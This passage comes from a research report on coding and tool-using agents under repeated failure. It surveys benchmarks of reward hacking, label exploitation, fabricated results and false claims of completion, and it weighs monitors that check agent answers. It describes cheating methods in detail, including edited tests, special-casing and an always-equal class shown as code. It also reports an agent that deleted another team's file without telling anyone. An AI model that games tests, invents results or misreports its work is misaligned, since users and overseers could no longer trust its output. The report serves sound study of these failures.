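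The remedy is to check the judge's decisions by hand, separately for early and late attempts, including runs it did not flag. Vaid's procedure is a useful example, although its readers were language models. An automatic detector flagged suspicious code, and readers who did not know the experimental condition then checked every flagged submission and a random 10% of the rest. In the first experiment, 78% of the detector's flags were correct. After Vaid revised the detector, more than 99% were.

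## When tests or scores keep coming back bad

Coding agents get most of their rejections from failing tests and low scores. Two experiments have followed agents through long series of these rejections. In ImpossibleBench, the tests contradict the task description, so every honest submission fails. In AgentPressureBench, a user keeps asking for a higher score on data whose correct answers the agent can look up. Agents often took shortcuts in both. They took somewhat more in ImpossibleBench when they could resubmit, and took them much sooner in AgentPressureBench when the user pushed harder. But many shortcuts came before the agents had been rejected many times.

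### One submission or several

Zhong and colleagues compared runs that allowed one submission with runs that allowed several and reported the failed tests after each. Averaged over eight models, the pass rate on ordinary SWE-bench tasks rose from 80% to 83% with the extra submissions. On tasks whose tests require two different results for the same input, the cheating rate rose from 33% to 38%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that models may be more likely to cheat after legitimate attempts fail, although most of the cheating occurred without a second submission.

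Extra submissions helped honest work more than cheating, as a share of the runs that had not already succeeded. With one submission, 20 of every 100 ordinary tasks failed, and further submissions turned 3 of those (15%) into passes. On the conflicting tasks, 67 of every 100 runs had no successful cheat after one submission, and further submissions turned 5 of those (about 7%) into successful cheats.

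These averages can also give a rough estimate of the hazard. If agents behave the same way on their first submission in both conditions, and every run without a shortcut uses all ten submissions, the hazard is 33% at the first submission and averages less than 1% over the next nine. That would be the opposite of the pattern in Anthropic's account of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where special cases appeared only after repeated failures.

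Both assumptions are doubtful, though. An agent that knows it has nine submissions left loses little by trying an honest solution first, so some cheats may move from the first submission to a later one. And when some agents stop early, fewer runs are left that could still cheat, which raises the chance of a first shortcut at each submission among the rest. To settle the matter, a builder would need to know on which attempt each run first took a shortcut.

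An agent that makes only one submission may also have seen its code fail beforehand. In the version of ImpossibleBench with full tools, the agent has a shell and can read the tests, so it can run them before it submits anything. Some of the 33% may therefore have come after several such failures. The comparison measures the effect of official rejections on top of any failures the agent saw in its own test runs.

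Whether the extra submissions are worth having depends on how many tasks have faulty tests. If a share q of tasks is impossible and the rest are ordinary, then per hundred tasks the extra submissions add

3 × (1 − q) passes and 5 × q shortcuts.

The extra passes and extra shortcuts are equal when q, the share of impossible tasks, is 37.5%. If only 5% of tasks are impossible, the builder gains 2.85 passes for every 0.25 extra shortcuts, which is a good trade unless a shortcut does more than about eleven times as much harm as a real fix does good. But this calculation overstates the benefit of retries because it counts every pass on an ordinary task as a real fix. Zhong and colleagues read some of the passing runs on ordinary tasks that their judge had flagged, and found that most were cheating attempts that used the same methods of editing tests and special-casing.

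### Rates by model and by benchmark

On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 cheated in 54% of runs, Claude Opus 4.1 in 50% and OpenAI's o3 in 49%. The average over all eight models was 38%, so the other five (o4-mini, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Qwen3-Coder) must have averaged about 30%. GPT-4.1 cheated least of the OpenAI models, with only 13 successful cheats to classify across two versions of the setup. More capable models generally cheated more, but the newer Claude models, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4, cheated less than Sonnet 3.7.

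GPT-5's rate was even higher on the one-off tasks, at 76%. One plausible reason is that a test with a single wrong value is easier to pass, because the agent can write code that returns that value. Conflicting tests can't both pass unless the code behaves differently on two identical calls or the agent edits a test.

The choice of benchmark mattered far more than the choice among the leading models. GPT-5 cheated on only 2.9% of one-off LiveCodeBench tasks, 73 percentage points less than on SWE-bench. Both benchmarks allowed ten submissions, so the number of rejections can't explain the gap. The tasks differ in several other ways. In the default LiveCodeBench setup, the model receives a function signature and the tests in its prompt and writes back a single function. It has no tools, so it can't edit the test file. On SWE-bench, it has a shell, a text editor and a whole project to change.

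Zhong and colleagues tested the effect of tools separately. On SWE-bench, a fuller set of tools raised both the ordinary pass rate and the cheating rate. Results on LiveCodeBench were less clear, but most models cheated more with tools even when their ordinary performance got worse, with o3 as the main exception. They suggest that models are more inclined to cheat with tools because developers mostly train them in setups that include tools. If so, a fully equipped coding agent will probably take more shortcuts than tests of the model without tools would indicate. The wording of the instructions also had a large effect, in some cases much larger than the five points from extra submissions.

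### Four ways past an impossible test

Zhong and colleagues sorted the successful cheats into four kinds. The simplest is to modify the test. One test from a machine-learning library required that two objects not be the same. Claude Sonnet 3.7 deleted the word "not" and added a comment saying that Python classes work this way, although its instructions prohibited modifying the tests, in capital letters.

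The second kind, special-casing, leaves the test file unchanged. GPT-4.1 wrote code that checked for `other_method`, the exact attribute name used in a test, and swapped in an object that returned the string needed to pass the test.

A third kind changes what it means for two values to be equal. If the tests for `minutes` required "2h" to give both 120 and 121, an agent could define a new sort of number:

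```
class Minutes(int):
    def __eq__(self, other):
        return True
```

If the function returns `Minutes(120)`, a comparison with 120, 121 or any other number succeeds. This is a simplified version of GPT-5's trick with an object that equalled any string.

The last kind stores extra information so that the same input can give different results at different times. Claude Sonnet 3.7's call counter did this, and o3 did it more subtly. The altered test in o3's task required two database fields to be unequal, then compared their order, then required them to be equal. The agent made the order comparison set a hidden flag that changed the result of every later equality check.

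Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly cheated by modifying tests, which made up more than 79% of their cheats on the conflicting tasks. GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four methods in more than 14% of their cheats, and on the one-off tasks OpenAI's models relied mainly on special-casing. Claude Opus 4 sorted the cheats, with the instruction that every transcript was a successful cheat, so the boundaries between methods depend on one model's judgement. The broad difference still matters in practice, because a builder who watches only for edits to test files would catch most of the Claude cheats and miss many of GPT-5's.

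### Shortcuts that came before any rejection

On SWE-bench, agents cheated more on the impossible versions of easier tasks than on those of harder ones. We would expect the opposite if they cheated mainly because repeated failure had left them no honest options. One plausible explanation is the effort of cheating in a large codebase, mentioned earlier. Another is that an agent on an easy task soon has everything right except the altered test, so a shortcut would remove its only remaining failure, while an agent on a hard task still has real bugs to work on. This would fit Anthropic's description of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

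Vaid's newer experiments on impossible problems, from November 2026, involved six frontier models and 20,111 agents. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests is accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before any work had been rejected and while the shared record of their teammates' work was still empty. In the experiment described earlier, no agent with an empty record cheated. The cheating rate before any rejection therefore depends on the setup, and a rise after rejections means little unless the builder knows the starting rate.

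Rejecting a cheat doesn't reliably stop the next one. In Vaid's experiments, 34% of agents cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat. Accepting one seems to be worse. Among agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% went on to cheat on the next problem, even though its record was empty. The rate was only 32% among agents whose earlier record had been empty too. In loops that handle several tasks in one session, a checker that accepts a shortcut on the first task may therefore make shortcuts more likely on later ones.

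### Asking again for a better score

Unlike a test suite, which an agent can pass in full, a score can nearly always go up. *Chasing the Public Score* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2026) studies users who supervise a coding agent by watching a single score and asking the agent to raise it. The agent writes machine learning code that trains a predictor on examples with known answers, called labels, and the user measures the predictor on examples kept aside for evaluation. The study used two evaluation sets. The public set was in the agent's workspace, with its labels included. The private set stayed hidden and served the same purpose as held-out tests.

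An agent that uses the public labels as a shortcut can raise the public score without making the predictor better on new data. Chen and colleagues call this exploitation and count a run as exploitative if it happens in at least one round.

They began with a small trial on census data, with 600 training examples and 200 in each evaluation set. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each did five runs of up to ten rounds. In every round, the agent rewrote a single script, and the user reported the public score and asked for another improvement. All ten runs exploited the labels and reached a public score of 100%, while accuracy on the private examples stayed near 81%. GPT-5.4 first did so at round 1.4 on average and Opus 4.6 at round 3.6. An average of 1.4 over five runs means that at least three GPT-5.4 runs exploited the labels in round 1, before the user had reported any score.

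The full benchmark, AgentPressureBench, has 34 tasks adapted from public competitions on the website Kaggle. Ten use tables, twelve use text and twelve use images. The tasks include predicting house prices, grading essays and marking organs in MRI images. Each comes as a small project with instructions, data and a weak but working predictor. The agent can list, read, search and edit files, and a round ends when it runs the evaluation or has used ten actions. The user then reports the latest public score and asks for a better one, for up to 30 rounds.

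Thirteen agents attempted each task three times, for a total of 1,326 runs, of which 403 (30%) were exploitative. Exploitation occurred on every task and with every agent except Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-5 mini screened each round, and GPT-5.4 reviewed the flagged rounds. Chen and colleagues report that GPT-5.4's judgements agreed closely with those of human annotators. But GPT-5.4 did not review any exploitation that GPT-5 mini missed, so the true number may be somewhat higher.

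The GPT and Claude families behaved quite differently.

| | GPT family | Claude family |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitative runs | 61.0% | 27.3% |
| Mean round of first exploit | 10.16 | 11.95 |
| Median round of first exploit | 7 | 10 |
| Exploitative rounds that tuned settings on the public set | 2.0% | 14.7% |
| Exploitative runs that continued to the round limit | 6.8% | 33.1% |

GPT agents mostly copied the public labels straight into their predictions (94.1% of their exploitative rounds), while Claude agents more often added the public examples to the training data (70.8%). Copying gives a perfect public score at once but contributes nothing to the private one. Training on the labels also inflates the public score, but the resulting predictor still works to some degree on new examples. This probably explains why Chen and colleagues found a larger gap between public and private scores for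 the GPT family. It also explains why so few exploitative GPT runs lasted all 30 rounds, since many stopped soon after reaching a perfect score.

The family averages hide large differences between models. GPT-5.4 exploited the labels in 97.1% of its runs and GPT-5.3 Codex in 91.2%. The group averages therefore imply rates of about 15% for GPT-5.2 and 41% for GPT-5.2 Codex. The Llama and DeepSeek agents together produced only about 15 of the 403 exploitative runs.

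### Whether stronger agents exploit more

To compare exploitation with capability, Chen and colleagues ranked the agents on each task by their best private score and averaged the ranks. The correlation between this measure and the exploitation rate was 0.77 after five rounds and 0.72 after 30, where 1 means that the two orderings match exactly. Chance alone would rarely produce either figure with thirteen unrelated agents (p = 0.0023 and p = 0.0054).

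However, the agents come from four families, and models in a family share much of their training, so the correlation may partly reflect differences between developers. Exploitation also affects the measure of capability. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3 Codex had average ranks of 0.58 and 0.54 after 30 rounds, where 1 is the best, because many of their runs stopped at a perfect public score, which left no time to improve the predictor. But training on the public labels gives an agent extra data, which could slightly raise its private score.

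ImpossibleBench also supports the conclusion that more capable models generally exploit more, with similar exceptions. Some positive relation is expected, because a more capable agent is better at finding the labels and at writing a cheat that works. But neither result is a reason for a builder to choose a weaker model, since the exploitation rates of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which come from the same developer, differ by more than 80 percentage points. It is worth measuring the particular model's rate directly.

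### What thirty rounds measure

Many rounds in AgentPressureBench follow a success, because the user asks for another improvement even after the score has gone up. A first exploit at round 10 therefore doesn't mean that the agent cheated after ten rejections. With each round, the agent also has more time to look around the workspace and find the labels, while it uses up its honest ideas and further gains get harder. Any of these could lead to an exploit at round 10 even if rejection itself had no effect.

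The most useful evidence here comes from an experiment that varied how much pressure the user's message applied through its tone and content. The mean first exploit came at round 19.67 under weaker pressure and round 4.08 under stronger pressure. Since agents under stronger pressure found and used the labels in about four rounds, the time needed to find them can hardly explain a delay of nearly twenty. Pressure might still work partly by making agents search sooner.

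The small trial suggests that access to the labels matters too. The agent received the path to the public evaluation file at the start, and GPT-5.4 usually exploited it in the first round. In the larger benchmark, the agent had a whole project to explore, and exploitation came later. But the larger benchmark's tasks were also more varied and left more room for honest improvement, so comparing the two results doesn't isolate the effect of having to find the file.

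The averages also give no sign that the hazard grows from round to round. If it rose with each request, the midpoint, the round by which half of a family's first exploits had happened, would come later than under a constant hazard. In both families it came earlier. The GPT family's total of 61.0% over 30 rounds corresponds to a constant hazard of about 3.1% per round, which would put the midpoint at round 12, but it was round 7. For the Claude family, a constant hazard of 1.1% would put the midpoint at round 14, but it was round 10. These calculations assume that runs without an exploit lasted all 30 rounds.

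As the previous section explained, selection could be hiding a rise in exploitation within each agent, because the GPT family mixes an agent that exploits in 15% of its runs with one that does so in 97%. If GPT-5.4 had the same 11% chance of exploiting the labels in every round, regardless of how often the user had asked, it would reach its total of 97.1% and first exploit at about round 8 on average. The reported mean for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 together is 8.25, and GPT-5.4 supplied nearly nine tenths of those runs. Its behaviour is therefore roughly consistent with a constant chance, but this is weak evidence because many other patterns would give the same mean. For the same reason, the average round reveals little about the effect of repetition.

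Researchers could test this more cleanly by telling every agent at the start that the public file contains the labels, then randomly assigning each one complaints, bare scores or neutral requests to continue. If the agents with neutral messages exploited the labels just as early as the others, extra time would be the cause. If complaints made the difference, the builder should change the requests in the user's messages or in the program that writes them.

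Each additional round gives an agent another opportunity to take a shortcut, so the chance that a run includes one rises even if the risk per round stays constant. At 11% per round, 11% of runs would include a shortcut after one round, 44% after five and 69% after ten. Builders who lowered the limit on rounds would therefore see fewer runs with shortcuts, whether or not rejection changes the agent's behavior.

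Submissions can also help an agent find a shortcut. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks before its release. In some cases, the model put code into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. An agent that can submit many times and see detailed results may learn what hidden tests contain, which is a reason not to show it the results of those tests while it works.

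### Where the newest models stand

Most of the rates so far come from models that their developers have since replaced. But in June 2026, METR detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent loop. METR cautioned that the prompts in a loop can affect such rates.

By December, the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic were far less likely to cheat on complex tasks, according to Cawley's (2026) TechRadar article, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. The results match those of Gray Swan's reward-hacking test, and 何 (2026), in *OpenAI與Anthropic新模型評測出爐 複雜任務作弊率大降至5%以下*, also attributes the warning in TechRadar's headline to Gray Swan. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists rates of 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Google's newest models are less consistent, at 8.0% for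 Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen, though both rates are far below that of the older Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Gray Swan's rates are the share of all runs in which agents cheated to complete ordinary tasks, which is different from what ImpossibleBench measures. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios spread over 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. The test counts tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. That is a serious failure, but it isn't a response to a test that keeps failing. A low rate here therefore doesn't establish that GPT-6.2 Astra would do better than GPT-5 after ten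 failed submissions in a row.

Other tests rank the same models differently. Gray Swan's results put Fable 5.2 level with Opus 5.5, at 4.1%. On an unfinished benchmark of tempting shortcuts that peralice describes, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%. Fable's rate was close to zero in nearly every environment, and most of its cheating came from two. In the flagged runs from those two, Fable had described its solutions with numbers that differed slightly from those in its code, but by enough to matter. These runs had looked like false alarms before a closer reading.

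One of peralice's checks is closer to a loop that keeps returning bad scores. Fable 5.2 had to speed up a program in a task with known scoring flaws, and peralice raised the target so that the model couldn't easily reach it. The model moved an unusual amount of work outside the part of the program that the scorer measured, and it tailored its optimisations to the evaluation data. This is a single task in an experiment that peralice calls very tentative, but it suggests that a model that takes few shortcuts on average can still take them when the target is hard.

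The line about a benchmark sharply reduced cheating in Fable 5.2 but barely affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1, whose cheating rate was 57% without the line and 53% with it. If newer models respond more strongly to signs that they are being tested, part of the improvement in published cheating rates may not carry over to ordinary use.

OpenAI's system cards cover situations close to repeated failure. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests of deception in coding and of whether the model leaves a planted shortcut alone while it works on difficult security problems. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "Blocker Deception". Mowshowitz's review of that card, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), relays OpenAI's finding that both models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. GPT-6.2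 Astra also showed more signs of recognising evaluations. A model can thus take few shortcuts and still give the user an incomplete account of what went wrong.

Builders can't apply a model's rate from one test to another loop, because rates vary widely between tests even for a single type of behaviour. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a model in the DeepSeek-R1 series. But in AgentPressureBench, DeepSeek R1 was among the agents that rarely exploited the labels.

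The safest course is to test the loop itself on some impossible tasks, with the same model, tools and instructions it will use in practice. A few dozen tasks with a contradictory test would be enough to distinguish a shortcut rate near GPT-5's 54% from one of a few percent, but not 0.8% from 4.1%. Small differences like that matter at scale. 何 notes that agents may handle thousands of checks a day. At 5,000 tasks a day, even a rate of 0.8% would mean 40 shortcuts.

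## When tools keep failing: invented results and honest reports

A coding agent whose test fails still has code it can change, but an agent whose database query fails may have no data to work with, and often only a person reading the final answer will check it. The agent can then report the failure or make up a result. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* has the most direct evidence on which of these agents do and whether repeated failures make a difference.

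### Nine kinds of tool failure

The paper's test environment, RetryRealistic, gives an agent eight tools for jobs such as reading files, running shell commands, querying databases and calling a web service. The files and databases are real and the web service runs on a local server, so a "permission denied" error comes from the operating system. Each of the 30 tasks has a known answer and a second way to reach it. In each faulted run, one chosen call is set to fail in one of nine ways. Timeouts, network errors and locked databases clear up on half of the retries, while the other six faults never do.

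Four agents each did 525 faulted runs of up to 20 steps. Claude Opus 5.5 compared each final answer with the known one and labelled the run correct, fabricated (a wrong or unsupported value stated as fact) or an honest failure. Runs that gave no answer also count as honest failures, so some runs with that label stopped without explanation. The researchers chose these three labels because finer ones, such as "retry loop" and "drift", were unreliable. Two judges agreed on the finer labels in 67% of 216 runs, and on the three simpler ones in 94%.

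| Agent | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9% | 55.2% | 18.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.7% | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 26.9% | 67.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 62.9% |
| All four | 17.3% | 37.1% | 45.6% |

Haiku gave nearly as many correct answers as DeepSeek but made up answers more than three times as often. When Haiku failed to find the right answer, it made one up about half the time, while DeepSeek did so about a sixth of the time. A builder who compared the two only on correct answers would miss this difference in fabrication.

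The kind of fault mattered even more than the model.

| Fault | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 38.3% | 22.2% | 39.5% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 28.1% | 55.6% |
| Permission denied | 15.3% | 78.1% | 6.6% |
| Timeout | 14.7% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Network error | 13.9% | 27.8% | 58.3% |
| Login required | 13.2% | 53.4% | 33.3% |
| Command failed | 11.1% | 33.3% | 55.6% |
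| Not found | 11.1% | 30.3% | 58.6% |
| Database locked | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |

Agents reported failure honestly far more often after permission errors than after any other tool failure, but they fabricated results about as often as after timeouts. They rarely found the right answer after a permission error, partly because the experiment stopped them from changing the file's permissions, so more of these runs ended in honest failure. Among runs without a correct answer, 16% ended in fabrication after a permission error, compared with 63% after partial data.

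The 38.3% fabrication rate for partial data is probably too low. In 84 of the 307 runs where this fault fired, it changed nothing, for example because the query returned only one row. If none of those 84 runs ended in fabrication, the rate among the affected runs would be about 56%.

### A correct sum of half the rows

In one of the paper's examples, an agent had to add up the revenue in a table, but the read returned only half of the rows and no error. The agent reported "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00", about a third less than the true total of $48,750.

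The agent added the numbers correctly, and every number came from a tool, but it had no evidence for the word "all". A user would have no reason to doubt the figure, and the agent had received no error that would prompt it to retry. The paper calls this silent ingestion. When a call returned partial or malformed data, the agent repeated the call at most once in 91% of runs, and 28% of those runs ended in fabrication.

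Because different faults affect different tasks, the researchers also ran a comparison that kept the task and the failing call the same and changed only what the call returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs with partial data, 19.8% with an empty result and 16.0% with an explicit denial. They also gave more correct answers after a denial than with partial data (60.5% versus 42.0%), presumably because the denial prompted them to try the other route. The effect was much weaker for the smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, whose fabrication rate fell only from 37% with partial data to 33% with a denial, while DeepSeek's fell from 25% to 0%.

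Other experiments also found that agents respond to error messages much more reliably than to bad data. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) put one fault into each run of a set of multi-step tasks. Six models treated an explicit error as a problem in 91.3% of trials, but a plausible wrong value in only 58.8%. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the call had worked, so some of the 58.8% may be cases where the model would have reported a problem even if the value had been correct.

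*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash with a tool that never returned a usable value. When the tool reported an error, the model gave no dishonest answers. When the tool reported success but replaced the value with "[REDACTED]", 45.3% of answers were dishonest. However, Sethi and colleagues count repeating an unusable value as fabrication. A user will notice the problem if told that an account balance is "[REDACTED]", but not if given an invented revenue figure of 32,000.

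Thinking in writing before each action seems to reduce fabrication. When the RetryRealistic agents had to act without it, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, and from 38% to 52% on partial data, while the share of correct answers stayed the same. But models trained to reason at length aren't necessarily safer. In Kraishan's experiment, the share of faults that reasoning models noticed was 9.3 percentage points lower than for non-reasoning models from the same families.

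### Whether repeated failure leads to invention

For the six faults that never clear up, RetryRealistic's results show the opposite of the pattern one might expect, in which an agent retries a few times, fails and eventually makes something up.

| Retries of the same visibly failing call | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 20.7% | 34.3% | 45.1% | 1,322 |
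| 2 | 11.9% | 69.0% | 19.0% | 84 |
| 3 or more | 7.0% | 82.2% | 10.9% | 129 |

Fabrication falls by two thirds as retries increase, from 20.7% to 7.0%, whereas it should rise if failure led to invention. The 7.0% represents only nine runs, but even the upper end of its 95% interval, about 13%, is well below 20.7%. Agents that retried often also had more opportunity to fabricate, since they rarely found the right answer. Among runs without a correct answer, 38% of those with at most one retry ended in fabrication, compared with 8% of those with three or more.

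This doesn't prove that retrying makes agents honest, because nobody assigned the retries at random. An agent that misses a fault has no reason to retry, so the runs with partial data should nearly all be in the top row of the table. Those runs also have the highest fabrication rate of any fault, with about 124 fabrications in 324 runs. If all of them are in the top row, removing them lowers its rate from 20.7% to about 15% and shrinks the gap to the bottom row from 14 points to 8.

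The fairest comparison is between runs where the agent could see that access had been refused. After permission and login errors, fabrication stayed between 11% and 15% however often the agent retried. For those errors, there is little sign that retrying prevents or causes fabrication.

Some of the remaining gap may come from differences between agents, since the table combines four models and the ones that retry most may also be the most honest. The broad definition of honest failure could also contribute, because it includes runs where an agent uses up its 20 steps on retries before it can answer. Randomly assigning the number of further failures after the first visible error would separate these effects.

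*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) found a similar pattern on different tasks, in which coding agents operate simulated shopping, payment and music apps. Failed runs were more likely to end with an honest report if the agent had repeatedly tried to place the same order. In runs that ended with a false claim of success, the agent more often only looked things up and changed nothing. This evidence has the same weakness, because an agent that tries to place an order three times has probably seen it fail.

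### When the loop demands an answer

In RetryRealistic, an agent could end the run at any time by reporting that the data was unavailable. Without the monitor, the loop accepted that report as readily as a number, so inventing a figure gained the agent nothing. In ImpossibleBench, an agent could pass only by taking a shortcut. This may be why extra submissions there led to slightly more cheating, while extra retries in RetryRealistic were associated with less fabrication. The low fabrication rate after three retries is therefore poor evidence about what an agent will do in a loop that accepts only a pass.

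Agents sometimes invent results after a visible failure if the user insists on an answer. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Transparent Agents*, showed six models a failed tool call, such as a missing attachment or a crashed test run, and then asked for the final reply. Without special instructions, 22.8% of replies falsely claimed success. The three models tested first, which included GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, almost never did so when the request was neutral or merely urgent, but did so in 85.0% of replies when the user demanded a choice between fixed options. The forced-choice requests used different tasks from the neutral ones, so the wording may not explain the whole difference.

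Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, found high rates of concealment in somewhat older models. They disabled the tool for reading files and asked questions about an attached file. Although the error was visible, agents answered without mentioning the failure in 27.5% (GPT-4.1) to 97.5% (Kimi K2) of runs. Requiring a strict answer format, such as multiple choice, made concealment more common.

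Sethi and colleagues read the standard prompts of nine widely used agent frameworks and found that none specified what to do when a tool fails. When they added an instruction to write "OK" or "FAILED" on a line before the answer, depending on whether the tool had returned a usable value, dishonest answers fell from 14.1% to 0.9%. Zhu and colleagues reduced false claims of success from 22.8% to 0.8% with a template for reporting the status, evidence, limitation and next action. Every task in both experiments had a failed tool, so neither measured how often agents would wrongly report failure when the tool had worked.

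Telling agents to be honest helped less. In RetryRealistic, agents fabricated results in 13.7% of runs when the prompt told them never to state a value they had not obtained from a tool, compared with 17.3% without that instruction. The instruction didn't help with partial data, where the agent had obtained the value from a tool.

### Checking an answer against the data

The RetryRealistic researchers also built a monitor, part of which checks the final answer in four stages. In the first stage, code extracts the main values from the answer and rejects it if none of them appears in any tool output. If the answer has no value to check, the second stage asks the agent to restate its result. The third stage recalculates sums, averages and counts from the rows the agent retrieved. It runs before the first stage can reject an answer, because a correct total may not appear in any tool output. In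 the last stage, Claude Sonnet 4.6 judges whether the answer addresses a different question from the one in the task. If an answer is rejected, the agent receives an explanation and may revise it once.

With the monitor, fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8% of runs and correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%. The improvement can't all be credited to the four stages, because once an error had appeared, Sonnet also reviewed the agent's work after every step and could send it corrections. Sonnet is a stronger model than any of the four agents, so some of the improvement may come from its advice. Haiku fabricated less with the monitor, but its rate of correct answers fell by 5.7 percentage points.

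The researchers had first tried asking a model whether the answer was fabricated. It rejected 118 answers, of which 39 were correct and 46 were wrong. Code that looks for a number in the tool outputs is much less likely to reject a correct answer.

But the revenue total of 32,000 would pass all four stages. The recalculation uses the same half of the rows and gets the same sum, and the answer addresses the right question. On partial data, the monitor lowered fabrication only from 38.3% to 32.1%. It never acted in 224 of the 324 partial-data runs, because it acts only after an error and those runs had none.

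To catch missing data, the loop needs information that the agent didn't receive. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, get it by sending extra queries. They tested 15 public research databases and found that 11 sometimes return a wrong result without an error, for instance by ignoring a misspelled filter. Their check for counts uses a simple identity. For any two conditions A and B,

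N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A),

where N is the number of matching records. Suppose a catalogue has 90 frozen samples, of which 30 are from 2025. A working database returns 30 for frozen samples from 2025 and 60 for all other frozen samples, which add up to 90. A database that ignores the year returns 90 both times, and 90 + 90 is not 90. For the revenue table, the loop could ask separately how many rows there were and compare that with the number it had received.

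Dip and colleagues then tested how the loop should handle a count that fails the check. Without a check, their seven models gave wrong answers in 74.0% of faulted runs.

| What the loop does with a suspect count | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.0% |
| Warns the agent | 70.1% |
| Warns the agent and permits "cannot be determined" | 18.2% |
| Withholds the count | 1.7% |

The warning alone had almost no effect, although many agents mentioned it in their answers and stated lower confidence. Unlike in silent ingestion, these agents had evidence of a fault and still reported the number. Permission to leave the question open helped a lot on average, but one model still gave wrong answers in 59% of runs. Withholding the count worked for every model and didn't reduce correct answers when the database was working. However, it mostly replaced wrong answers with no answer, and it was less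 effective on new kinds of faults, where it reduced wrong answers from 61.1% to 24.5%.

### False claims that the work is done

An agent can also falsely claim to have completed an action. Advani studied 9,876 runs in which agents handled customer requests for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. In one, the agent told the customer that it had changed a reservation and refunded $686, but the database had no record of this. Runs with such false claims made up 45% of failed airline runs and 48% of failed shop runs. Because most runs succeeded, they made up about 6% of all runs across the three businesses.

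In the telecoms tasks, only 3% of failures ended with a false claim of success. The simulated customer could check the result independently, for example by looking at a phone, which may have exposed failures before the agent could declare success. Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis because it rests on a single set of tasks. In the simulated apps, 75.8% of failed runs ended with a false claim of success, but this figure covers only the two agent designs that sometimes admitted failure, and only the runs in which they recorded an outcome.

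Language-model judges were bad at spotting false claims of success. Shown a false success and a real one, the best judge would rate the false one as more suspicious about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The judges tended to accept confident wording as evidence that the work was done. When allowed to flag 10% of runs for review, a simple classifier trained on word frequencies caught 72% of false successes, while the best judge caught 13% under the same limit. Half of the classifier's flags were false alarms.

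Agents make false claims even when nothing has failed. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve recent models to review sets of files that they had the tools and the space to read. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one file entirely unread. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the agent claimed that its review was complete, and in another 27.5% it didn't disclose the gap. A builder who finds false claims after a series of rejections should therefore check how often the same agent makes them when nothing has been rejected.

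Some reports claim work the agent never did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes an agent that reported "All tests pass" after searching the test files without running them. Other reports describe real work that doesn't fulfill the request. In a case from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), an agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes and wrote "Done". But it had uploaded them to the wrong branch, so they never reached the user's pull request. A loop that only reran the tests would have accepted this claim.

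An agent's announcement of success is also a poor signal for ending a loop. In *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 30 models designed drones for a simulated mission, with up to ten trial flights before submitting a final design. In 39 sessions, the agent declared success with a design that fell clearly short of the target. One wrote "optimization complete" for a design with a survival rate of 50.1%, when it needed 75%. That agent hadn't yet seen the final result, so its claim was closer to a bad forecast than to a lie, but a loop that stopped on the claim would have ended with an inadequate design either way.

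The remedy is to check the system's state when the agent reports that it has finished. In *When the Consumer Is an Agent* (2026), a loop that relied on the agents' reports accepted false claims of completion in 21 of 56 trials without faults, and in 37 of 56 when the experimenters introduced faults. When the loop checked the state at the time of the report, it accepted one false claim in 56 trials without faults.

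## Repeating the same attempt, stopping early and overstepping permission

Many loops end badly even when the agent takes no shortcut and invents no result. An agent may spend every attempt on the same wrong idea, or quit when it could still have finished. It may also get past an obstacle by doing something the user never allowed. Any of these can follow a rejection, but repetition is the only one for which there is good evidence that the content of the rejection matters.

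### The same choice at a different speed

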